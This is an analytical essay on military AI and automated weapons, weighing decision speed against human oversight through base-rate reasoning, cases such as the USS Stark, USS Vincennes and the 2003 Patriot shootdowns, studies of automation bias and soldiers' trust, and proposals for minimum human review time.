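The usual argument for speed is that the side that decides faster gains an advantage in war. Major General Rupert Jones, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, says that an opponent who makes faster decisions will probably gain momentum, even if those decisions aren't perfect. This is also the reasoning behind Boyd's loop.

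The argument for responding quickly is strongest when an opportunity is brief, as when a missile is in flight or an enemy launcher is about to move. It is also stronger when commanders can correct a bad decision. A general can call back a reserve unit sent down the wrong road but can't undo a strike on the wrong building.

Keith Dear, who runs a technology centre at Fujitsu, goes further in the same article. He compares future war to stock trading, which people largely leave to computers, and calls keeping a person in the loop "a choice to lose". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, replies that people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it. If she is right, users of a faster system may also accept more of its mistakes.

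The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is a recent test of the idea. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, cites an official's estimate that image-recognition software raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude to the Maven targeting software raised the number to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, but Steckler judges that the faster targeting did not lead to strategic success. He compares the campaign to Vietnam, where counts of sorties and bombs were a notoriously poor measure of progress.

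Those 13,000 strikes average about 340 a day, or 7 percent of the 5,000 targets that staff could reportedly process daily. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since not every processed target becomes a strike and 5,000 may be a peak. Still, something other than targeting speed probably limited the campaign by then, perhaps aircraft, munitions, approvals or the number of targets worth hitting.

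One campaign can't settle the general question, and nobody knows how this one would have gone with slower targeting, but it does count against the claim that faster targeting is enough to win. Jones himself says that the purpose of fighting is still to influence populations, political leaders and armed forces, and destroying targets sooner may not change what those people decide. Ohlund now also describes speed as only part of the aim. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), he says the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time" and calls for experiments in which people weigh trade-offs with no perfect answer.

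There is better evidence that adopting new equipment quickly gives an advantage. In Ukraine, some senior leaders at first resisted first-person-view drones, and later drones guided by fibre-optic cable, because they seemed low-tech, a delay that faster targeting software would not have shortened. Steckler writes that this hesitation let Russia gain an early advantage, until demand from the front overcame the leaders' doubts.

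## What is the right-of-bang problem?

A faster system saves time only once it starts working, and many defensive systems start when an attack does. US Marines picture this on a timeline with the hostile event, or "bang", in the middle. Van Horne, in *Getting Left of Bang*, defines the bang as whatever event the defender is trying to prevent, such as a shooting or a bombing. The defender still has time to notice warning signs and intervene before the event (left of bang), but can only react after it (right of bang), when the attacker has the initiative.

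### From Combat Hunter to AI

The timeline comes from Combat Hunter, a training programme that taught Marines in the Iraq war to find attackers hiding among civilians. In *See, Assess, and Communicate*, Kobus, Palmer and colleagues (2010) date the programme to a request from General James Mattis in the autumn of 2006. Hollis (2014) dates it to 2007 in *Marine officers’ author new book designed to increase situational awareness*. Patrick Van Horne and Jason Riley, two Marine officers who had taught on the programme, brought the phrase to a wider public in their 2014 book *Left of Bang*.

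Marines on the course learn what is normal for a place (the baseline), look for departures from it (anomalies), and then decide what to do. An anomaly can be a vehicle parked where none should be or a deserted market. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Profiling and Tactical Tracking*, a handout for new officers, a Marine who observes three anomalies must make a decision. The options are to kill, capture or contact someone, or to leave them alone, which is allowed only after some form of contact. The handout also warns that an anomaly alone is not a reason to kill anyone.

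Kobus and colleagues tested the training by having about 40 Marines describe two photographs before and after the lessons on reading behaviour. The average number of meaningful observations rose from 3.3 to 5.1 for one photograph and from 3.8 to 5.7 for the other. But the Marines saw the same photographs both times, and nobody checked whether their interpretations were true, so the test can't show that they became better at predicting attacks.

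Writers on AI have adopted the timeline's "left" terminology. Hot Air's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With AI to See Days in Advance* (2021) quotes General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, on software that moved his staff "left of being reactive" by days. BriefGlance's *AI Predicts Future Threats, Revolutionizing US Defense Intelligence*, a promotional article, uses "right-of-boom" and "left-of-boom" for a product said to forecast threats up to a week ahead. "Right of bang" is not an established term for a fault in AI systems, and applying it to a system that waits for the attack extends the Marines' idea.

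### Why a fast reaction can still be too late

In a hypothetical ambush, the first explosion destroys one truck, and the attackers destroy another every ten seconds until the defence stops them. The convoy loses four trucks if that takes 35 seconds, two if it takes 15 seconds, and one even if the response is instantaneous. If a system waits for the hostile event before responding, extra speed can only reduce the damage that follows.

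The problem is more serious when the gap between the attack and the harm is shorter. When an enemy ship launches a missile, the attack has begun, but the crew under attack mainly wants to prevent the impact. A missile defence works to the right of the launch and to the left of the impact, so it has the seconds in between to respond. A bomb buried in the road leaves no such gap. The truck full of explosives leaves almost none once it reaches the convoy, so the drone has to act on signs that appear beforehand.

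### Predicting what someone will do

Sensors can measure a missile's speed and course after launch, but before launch the defender has to infer what a person intends, usually from ambiguous signs. The Marine handout gives the example of a car stopped at the roadside with its hood up. In the United States it has probably broken down, while in wartime Iraq it might have been a bomb, though many cars must have broken down there too. The person may also not have decided yet, so there is no settled intention to detect. SCSP and CETaS's *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025), a joint American and British report, lists modelling individuals' decisions among the challenges for AI that forecasts international events.

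Attackers are also rare in most places, which makes even a good detector's alarms unreliable. A detector might flag 99 percent of hostile contacts and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones. The chance that one of its alarms is right is the number of hostile contacts it flags divided by the total it flags. If p is the share of contacts that are hostile, this chance is 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)). The table applies the formula to 100,000 contacts.

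| Share of contacts that are hostile | Hostile contacts flagged | Harmless contacts flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |

The detector is the same in every row. An operator who learned to trust its alarms in a battle, where half the contacts were hostile, would be wrong to trust them on a quiet road. For 99 percent of its alarms to be correct when 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, the detector could flag only about 1 in every 100,000 harmless contacts.

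If a second detector also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance that the contact is hostile rises from 9 to 91 percent. This is the best argument for the Marines' rule of three anomalies. But warning signs are rarely independent. A car with its hood up, a driver walking away from it and a phone in the driver's hand look like three signs of a bomb, but an ordinary breakdown can produce all three.

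### A system that predicted attacks

The US-led command in Afghanistan built an AI warning system that ran full-time from October 2020 until the war ended in August 2021. Spahr (2024), who was chief of staff of the intelligence section that started the project, describes it in *Raven Sentry*. The software looked for signs of coming attacks on district and provincial centres and was meant to give 48 hours' warning. It used commercial satellite images, press reports and social media, and adjusted the risk for conditions that had favoured past attacks, such as a dark moon and no rain. It usually issued a warning only after detecting several anomalies.

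Analysts set the system to accept some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening, and checked its warnings against other intelligence. They put its accuracy at about 70 percent. Spahr doesn't define accuracy, so the figure could mean that 70 percent of warnings came true or that warnings preceded 70 percent of attacks. In testing, the system responded to more than 41 attacks in five provinces, usually more than 48 hours before they happened.

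Those provinces had a history of violence, which raised the odds that any warning would be right. The warnings could also cover long periods. One predicted an attack on the Jalalabad provincial centre between 1 and 12 July. If attacks on a centre came at random about once a month, a 12-day window would contain at least one about a third of the time. The results are promising, but without the false-alarm rate nobody can tell how much better than chance the warnings were.

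Raven Sentry's task was also easier than that of a weapon that judges individuals. It predicted where and roughly when an attack might come, and people then decided where to send reconnaissance and strike aircraft. A false alarm that sends a camera to the wrong town wastes a few hours. Spahr expects enemies to learn to trick such systems by corrupting their data, as Iraqi insurgents learned to burn tyres to blind American aircraft.

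### The Stark and the Vincennes

Two US warships made opposite mistakes in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 of its crew. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) later released his report in response to a freedom-of-information request.

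Sharp found that the crew had tracked the fighter continuously once the ship's radar picked it up. The fighter turned toward the ship at 30 miles, and the first missile struck less than five minutes later. The tactical action officer assumed that it would fly past, although its missiles had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles. The watch prepared to collect data for a routine report. The weapons control officer's post was empty, and the technician who operated the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun for shooting down missiles, had left on personal business.

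The automated aids did little because the automatic detector-tracker on the air-search radar was out of order and the Phalanx was in standby. The crew armed the launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar, only seconds before the first hit. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* adds that a technician heard the fighter's radar lock on, and that the crew radioed a second warning to the pilot about a minute before impact. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the tactical action officer, and the ship never fired.

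Sharp concluded that the combat system, properly used, could have protected the ship "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The captain, Glenn Brindel, disagreed. In a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but said the radars and electronics had not worked as advertised. The broken detector-tracker partly supports him, but faulty electronics can't explain the empty posts. The crew could have filled those posts and called the captain without deciding what the pilot intended.

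After the attack, the Navy told its captains more plainly that they could defend their ships before being shot at. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military jets also used. The cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry and found that the ship's automated combat system, Aegis, had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a civil air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. One also linked the aircraft to a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still picking up a military aircraft on the ground. The large displays didn't show altitude, so operators had to read it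 from smaller ones. The crew radioed warnings and got no answer. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

| | USS Stark | USS Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| What the sensors had | An armed fighter turning toward the ship | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code |
| What the crew believed | It would fly past | It was a fighter coming in to attack |
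| What the automated aids did | One had failed, and the crew left others off or in standby | Recorded the altitude and code correctly |
| What the ship did | Held its fire | Fired two missiles |

Fogarty thought that stress and fixation on the task might have led the crew to distort the data unconsciously, and that Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes might have held fire if he had relied on the system's data alone. This is a good argument for clearer displays but a weaker one for letting software decide, because measuring altitude, which Aegis did correctly, is much easier than judging what a pilot is about to do. The reminder after the Stark may have made Rogers more willing to fire, but its effect is hard to isolate because he was also in the middle of a gun battle.

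### Hostile act, hostile intent and imminence

The US military's 2005 standing rules of engagement let a unit defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate, and commanders judge it from all the facts known at the time. The rules set no probability threshold, so a probability of 9 or 91 percent doesn't by itself determine whether a unit may defend itself.

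Lawyers disagree about how early international law allows a state to act in self-defence. The United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack, but they define "imminent" differently. Some require the attack to be close in time, while others ask whether waiting would forfeit the last real chance to stop it. The second test allows earlier action and relies more on prediction.

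Sensors can detect a hostile act such as a missile in flight, but judging hostile intent takes interpretation. Once a war has begun, commanders can declare an enemy force hostile, and their troops may then attack its members without waiting for signs of intent. The problem becomes identifying who belongs to that force, and troops still have a legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians.

Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, sees a possible conflict between that duty and the right of self-defence when ships operate between peace and war. In her fictional example, a destroyer near a Chinese-held reef has set Aegis to require an operator's permission before firing. The alarm sounds less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit. She also explains that captains choose this setting because China could mistake one accidental launch for an attack. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation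 of Authority*, asks whether weapons that enter hostilities without human oversight can meet the traditional conditions for starting a just war, which include proper authority and last resort. That question applies to a system that fires first in peacetime, because it could start a war that no government had decided on.

Warning people or moving away early raises far fewer legal problems than using force early. A convoy can stop because a truck looks odd, without first determining what the driver intends. Some preparations fall in between. Aiming a weapon's radar at an aircraft harms nobody, but the pilot may reasonably take it as the start of an attack, just as a radar lock was a warning sign aboard the Stark.

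### What a defender can do beforehand

Weak predictions are useful when the response is reversible. When 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, the detector above raises about ten false alarms for each correct one. If each alarm stops the convoy for three minutes, the convoy loses about half an hour for every attack it avoids. Firing on the same alarms would destroy about ten harmless vehicles for each hostile one.

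| Early measure | If the contact is harmless | If the contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Look again with another sensor | The sensor loses some time | The second look may expose the attack, or use up the last useful seconds |
| Stop or reroute the convoy | The convoy loses a few minutes | People stay out of reach |
| Radio the contact | The driver or pilot is briefly distracted | The contact may turn away |
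| Call the crew and ready the defences | The crew loses sleep, and the other side may take alarm | The response is quicker |
| Fire | Innocent people may die | The attack may stop |

VanHerck described a sequence in which software detects a change, someone directs a satellite to take a closer look, and the commander may then move forces to deter an attack. Each step allows time to collect evidence before the next. But silence after a radio call is poor evidence, as the Vincennes case shows.

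Commanders can also limit where, when and against what a system may act. These limits reduce harm directly, and can make alarms more reliable by removing harmless contacts. If soldiers close the side roads before the convoy passes and keep away nine-tenths of the harmless traffic, about half of the alarms will be correct, up from 9 percent.

A geographic limit works only if the system knows its own position and the target's. Iran had declared a zone off-limits, and Iraq treated any ship inside it as hostile. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the Iraqi pilot was sure his target was inside the zone, while American tracking data put the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside.

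Rehearsal saves time that people would otherwise spend deciding. Van Horne tells police officers to work out before they arrive what is normal, what would stand out, and what they would do about it. A ship's crew could agree to man every post and call the captain whenever an armed aircraft turns toward them within missile range. Under that rule, the Stark's crew would have started preparing minutes earlier, but they would also have been interrupted on many other evenings. A machine needs the same instructions in advance, partly because a late order can delay the decision until after the bang.

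Montgomery's missiles arrive too quickly for any of this. A navy can authorise automatic fire against such attacks beforehand, but only at objects that behave like a missile already in flight. No airliner flies at three times the speed of sound, so an alarm based on that speed is far more reliable than a guess about a pilot's plans. Slower missiles are harder to tell from aircraft by speed alone.

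### When review begins only after harm

The Marines' phrase can also be extended to oversight, which is right of bang if nobody examines a system until it has killed the wrong people. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that fear of falling behind could lead militaries to field systems "before their limits are fully understood". An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that traditional command assumes people exercise authority through separate decisions at identifiable moments, and that this assumption can fail at machine speed. An investigator may then find no single decision to examine.

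Several proposals would move part of this work earlier. The Breaking Defense article calls for doctrine that defines how involved people should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, calls on Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions. Annett and Giordano want real-time diagnostics, error prediction and intervention procedures built into the system. A legal minimum would clarify who is responsible for a strike, but catching a fault while the system is running would require technical checks like the ones Annett and Giordano propose.

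Late review is a practical problem in defending against drones. Pete Newell, who ran the US Army's Rapid Equipping Force in Afghanistan, writes in The Cipher Brief's *The Drone War’s Real Problem Isn’t Technology* (2026) that nobody systematically measures whether fielded defences still work after the enemy adapts. He says an enemy can change a drone's software in hours, while the American response takes months. His old unit aimed for solutions within 90 days and sometimes delivered them in 72 hours. Newell now sells innovation services, so he has an interest in the remedy, but his basic point is sound. A defence may be useless a few months after passing its tests, and its users may learn this only when a drone gets through.

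Advance review can't find every fault, because some appear only in use. But investigators don't have to wait for deaths to find these. A detector that raises ten false alarms for each real one produces many cases in which a crew correctly held its fire. If the system also logs what it would have done with permission to fire, investigators can count the people it would have killed by mistake.

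## Can people still supervise a system that acts faster than they do?

To hold fire correctly, a crew needs time and evidence to question the machine's recommendation. Both are scarce when software goes from detection to recommendation in a second or two. People can approve each action, monitor the system and veto its actions, or set limits beforehand, and each kind of control fails differently under time pressure.

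### Approval, veto and preset limits

| Control | If the person does nothing | Time the person needs | Information the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The system holds fire | Enough to check each recommendation before its deadline | Evidence about the target besides the system's own label |
| Supervision with a veto | The system fires | Enough to notice an error and stop the system before it fires | The same evidence, and a display of what the system is about to do |
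| Limits set in advance | The system fires within the limits | Hours or days beforehand, none during the engagement | How the system behaves in the expected conditions, and who will be in the area |

Suppose 20 drones approach a base within a minute, and its one operator needs 12 seconds to check each. The operator can check only five. If the system needs approval for each engagement, the other 15 drones may get through. If the operator can only veto engagements, the system can engage all 20, but 15 of those engagements will be effectively unsupervised. The commander could instead authorise the system beforehand to engage anything that flies in from the sea during the next ten minutes. The commander has real control in this case if they know no friendly aircraft will take that route.

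A supervisor's veto cannot prevent the damage a faulty system does before the supervisor reacts. If the system fires at a wrong target every ten seconds, a supervisor who takes 25 seconds to notice and stop it will be too late to prevent three shots. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the interval between failure and correction the critical variable. It adds that operators need to understand the targeting system and the situation around the target, and to be able to question the software's output.

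### The Tornado

The US Army sent Patriot batteries to the 2003 Iraq war to stop ballistic missiles. The software classified the objects the radar tracked, and the crew decided whether to fire. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

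The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. According to the inquiry, they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The software also took into account whether an object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The battery sent an encrypted query and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

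The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, but not those specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

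The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped even if the crew had done nothing, because the system would have received new data. A minute is enough time to read a symbol and send a query, but the crew had little outside the Patriot system to check the symbol against. Someone with the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken IFF.

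Sources disagree about the timing. The Cove says three minutes passed between the software classifying the jet and the jet being destroyed, while Americans for Responsible Innovation says the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The inquiry's figure of one minute and The Cove's figure of three can both be right because they cover different intervals, but the ten-second figure is inconsistent with both. The inquiry is the better source because it had the jet's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

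### The Hornet and the official reviews

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If the three sites shared software or tracking data, their agreement was weak evidence that the target was a missile.

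Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing John Hawley's 2017 study *Patriot Wars*, says army units had put their launchers on standby after the Tornado incident as a safeguard, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. When the Hornet appeared as a threat, the tactical director took that step by ordering the launchers to ready status. He meant only to prepare to fire, but the order triggered an automatic engagement. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

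Clark and McLemore write that the accidents stopped once the army required a human order for each launch. They may be right about that later rule, but the first attempt to put a person back in control did not prevent the second shootdown.

In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted it, as FlightGlobal reports.

The official US and British reviews of the Tornado's loss emphasize different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The British inquiry listed the jet's IFF as one of eight contributory factors. Five others concerned the Patriot unit's classification criteria, rules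 of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation, and IFF procedures. If a crew can follow every rule and still kill two allies, the people who wrote the rules and set the criteria also bear some responsibility.

The US Army found a training problem among its Patriot officers. They had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had "atrophied", according to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

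The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for every missile.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but if the nine missiles and two aircraft were Patriot's only targets, 18 percent of its targets were friendly. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to cause two such incidents.

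The board wrote that the largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and for better data links between air-defence systems. The repairs and links would give operators better information. Without that information, more control would have been of limited use to the battery that shot down the Tornado.

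### When people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's correct output, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they disregarded accurate altitude data. Training people to avoid one error could make the other more common.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested both in 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from their wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether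 its source was described as having "undergone extensive testing" or as still being tested.

The researchers compared the West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, which used the same task. They included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The full study, run in 2022 and published in 2024, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Kahn and colleagues report that it found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are the most overconfident, and that participants were more likely to change their answers when the advice came from a well-tested source.

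| AI advice, easier rounds | Public | West Point |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated rate of switching when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The first two percentages count all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI. It is therefore the better guide to what happens when a machine errs, and it shows that the cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice.

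The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. If the advice was correct in about half of the trials, rejecting correct advice in 45 percent of all trials would mean rejecting it about 90 percent of the time it was given. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so many who were counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of these cases.

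The difference between the groups may not be due to military training. The cadets knew more about AI, took the test three years later and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. The public identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but that adjustment can't account for every difference between the groups.

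Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the source of advice was well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting well-tested sources more is sensible, but it couldn't help the cadets in this experiment because those sources were as likely to be wrong as the others.

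Unlike the Patriot crew, who saw a missile symbol from the start, the cadets judged each aircraft before they saw any advice. People may find it harder to form an independent view once they have seen the machine's answer. Designers could ask operators to judge first, but this takes time and requires a display that shows the raw evidence. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a threat because the software raises no alarm.

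Greater accuracy may make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An operator whose system is right 999 times in 1,000 gets little practice at overruling it. Exercises could include deliberate false classifications to give crews experience with false alarms, which the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 lacked.

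### What military users ask for

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The descriptions randomly varied nine attributes, including precision, autonomy, casualties and regulation. Lushenko reports in a Modern War Institute article that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers and that they were a convenience sample, not representative of the US military.

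On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and US regulation raised it almost as much. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 at their highest level. Whether China or Russia had also adopted the technology made no clear difference, which does not support the expectation that an arms race would make officers more trusting.

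Those effects suggest that officers would trade some human control for precision. Moving from the least to the most precise system raised trust by 0.11, while full autonomy lowered it by 0.09, or by 0.12 when the system carried out strikes. But the size of each effect depends partly on the levels Lushenko chose, so civilian deaths might have mattered less if the worst case had been milder.

Younger military personnel may accept different trade-offs. Lushenko gave a similar survey to nearly 500 trainee officers, who trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept imprecise systems, particularly when these contributed a lot to the mission.

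*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, collected through four questionnaires. Some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify and engage targets. They wanted weapons that could tell targets from non-targets, explain their outputs and stop on command. They also wanted to know a system's past failure rates and see test results from disinterested third parties.

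In written answers, soldiers asked for at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted no chance of friendly fire. But when asked how confident the AI would have to be before they acted on its output, they answered 70 to 80 percent on average. If a system's confidence scores are accurate, one in four contacts rated at 75 percent will be misidentified. The two answers may be compatible, because the confidence question covered several stages before an engagement as well as the engagement itself. The confidence questionnaires had only 22 and 10 respondents, so the averages are rough.

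*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots compared their role to that of a parent. They said they would feel responsible if an immature machine acted unethically and might not trust it less, but they would lose trust in a mature machine that did the same. Before trusting it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision and know that it was improving, though they doubted they could follow a machine's reasoning. Their forgiveness could be risky with a weapon, because an immature machine's mistakes can still kill people and someone has to decide when it has matured.

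None of these studies asked people to rank consistency, adaptability and speed against oversight, explanation and accountability, so the order of priority is unknown. The soldiers did name poor adaptability as a weakness and reliability as a concern. Lushenko's nine attributes did not include speed, consistency or adaptability, so his results can't show that officers care less about them. But precision mattered about as much to his officers as human control, which is evidence that users would not happily give up oversight for performance.

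### Missile defence without a person's approval

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads US Army Space and Missile Defense Command, argues for more automation in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He expects drone swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defences. According to the article, he wants defences accurate and trustworthy enough to stop drones and missiles without involving a human. In the quoted remarks, however, he asks only for software that identifies a threat and can then "auto-select the right interceptor", which need not mean that it also fires without approval.

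Gainey's argument is persuasive for large raids, where requiring approval for each shot may leave the base undefended. Adding operators would help only if they could divide the drones among themselves and had enough screens and data to check them. He also wants more sensors, intelligence and people for these defences, and according to the article he considers this more important than relying on autonomous weapons alone.

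The Patriot record supports automatic fire in some conditions but not others. In 2003 almost everything in the air was friendly, but if 200 drones raided a base that had grounded its own aircraft, almost everything would be hostile and a much smaller share of shots would be mistakes. Commanders could turn on an automatic mode for the raid and turn it off before friendly aircraft returned. They would need reliable information on where those aircraft were, and operators would need to know exactly what turning the mode on or off changed.

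### A legal minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but sets no minimum time for it. The five-second minimum would apply by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles. Commanders could waive it for operational need, and it would not apply to defences against incoming rockets, shells and similar munitions. The group also wants developers to document known failure modes and appropriate uses before the government awards a contract.

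The choice of five seconds rests partly on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. In those studies, drivers could not build even minimal awareness of a situation in less than about three seconds, and extra time brought little further benefit after about seven. The analogy is loose because a driver looks up at a road they can see, while a weapons operator may have to interpret a symbol for something many kilometres away. The group also cites research in which ten-second delays in position updates made combat identification worse. Those delays made the information outdated, so the finding doesn't show how long an operator can usefully spend thinking.

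The group uses the Tornado as an example, but a five-second minimum would have changed nothing for a crew that had about a minute. Requiring a check with a second, independent source might have saved the aircraft, but it could have been fatal for the battery if the missile had been real and the relay had failed.

A minimum review time would still stop a military from claiming human control over a weapon that gives its operator half a second. It would also let inspectors measure how much time the operator has. The delay would matter little in attacks that staff plan over minutes or hours. It would matter more in a fast fight against crewed aircraft or ships, where commanders would probably use the waiver often. An operator who spends the five seconds looking at the same wrong symbol will still approve the shot.

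The group claims that under realistic conditions, supervisors with a veto end up rubber-stamping the system's decisions. The Patriot shootdowns show that this can happen. But the West Point cadets, who had just seconds to study each aircraft, followed wrong advice in only about 8 percent of the trials that offered it, so rubber-stamping isn't inevitable. The cadets were not tired or under fire, though, and no one would have died if they had rejected a correct warning.

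### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 human approval became part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. One issue was whether current models are reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Anthropic wanted to keep safety guardrails on the use of its models, while the Pentagon wanted to preserve their full capabilities. In March Anthropic sued the Trump administration over being designated a supply chain risk. The group later wrote that the lawsuit was continuing while Claude was reportedly helping to generate targets in the Iran war.

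The group sees the dispute as one over who decides which guardrails apply, which is a separate question from whether the models are reliable. A developer may know more about how its model fails, but a military knows more about the mission and has to answer for the weapon's use. Even if both sides agreed on an error rate, they could disagree about who should decide whether it is acceptable.

The evidence on reliability favours caution about letting language models make lethal decisions alone. In the nuclear benchmark described earlier, recent models often gave different answers to the same escalation question. That benchmark tested strategic advice, so it doesn't measure how often models misidentify a tank or a drone. It also isn't evidence against the narrower software in a missile defence, which has a different task and needs its own tests.

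## What should a system do when orders and information arrive late?

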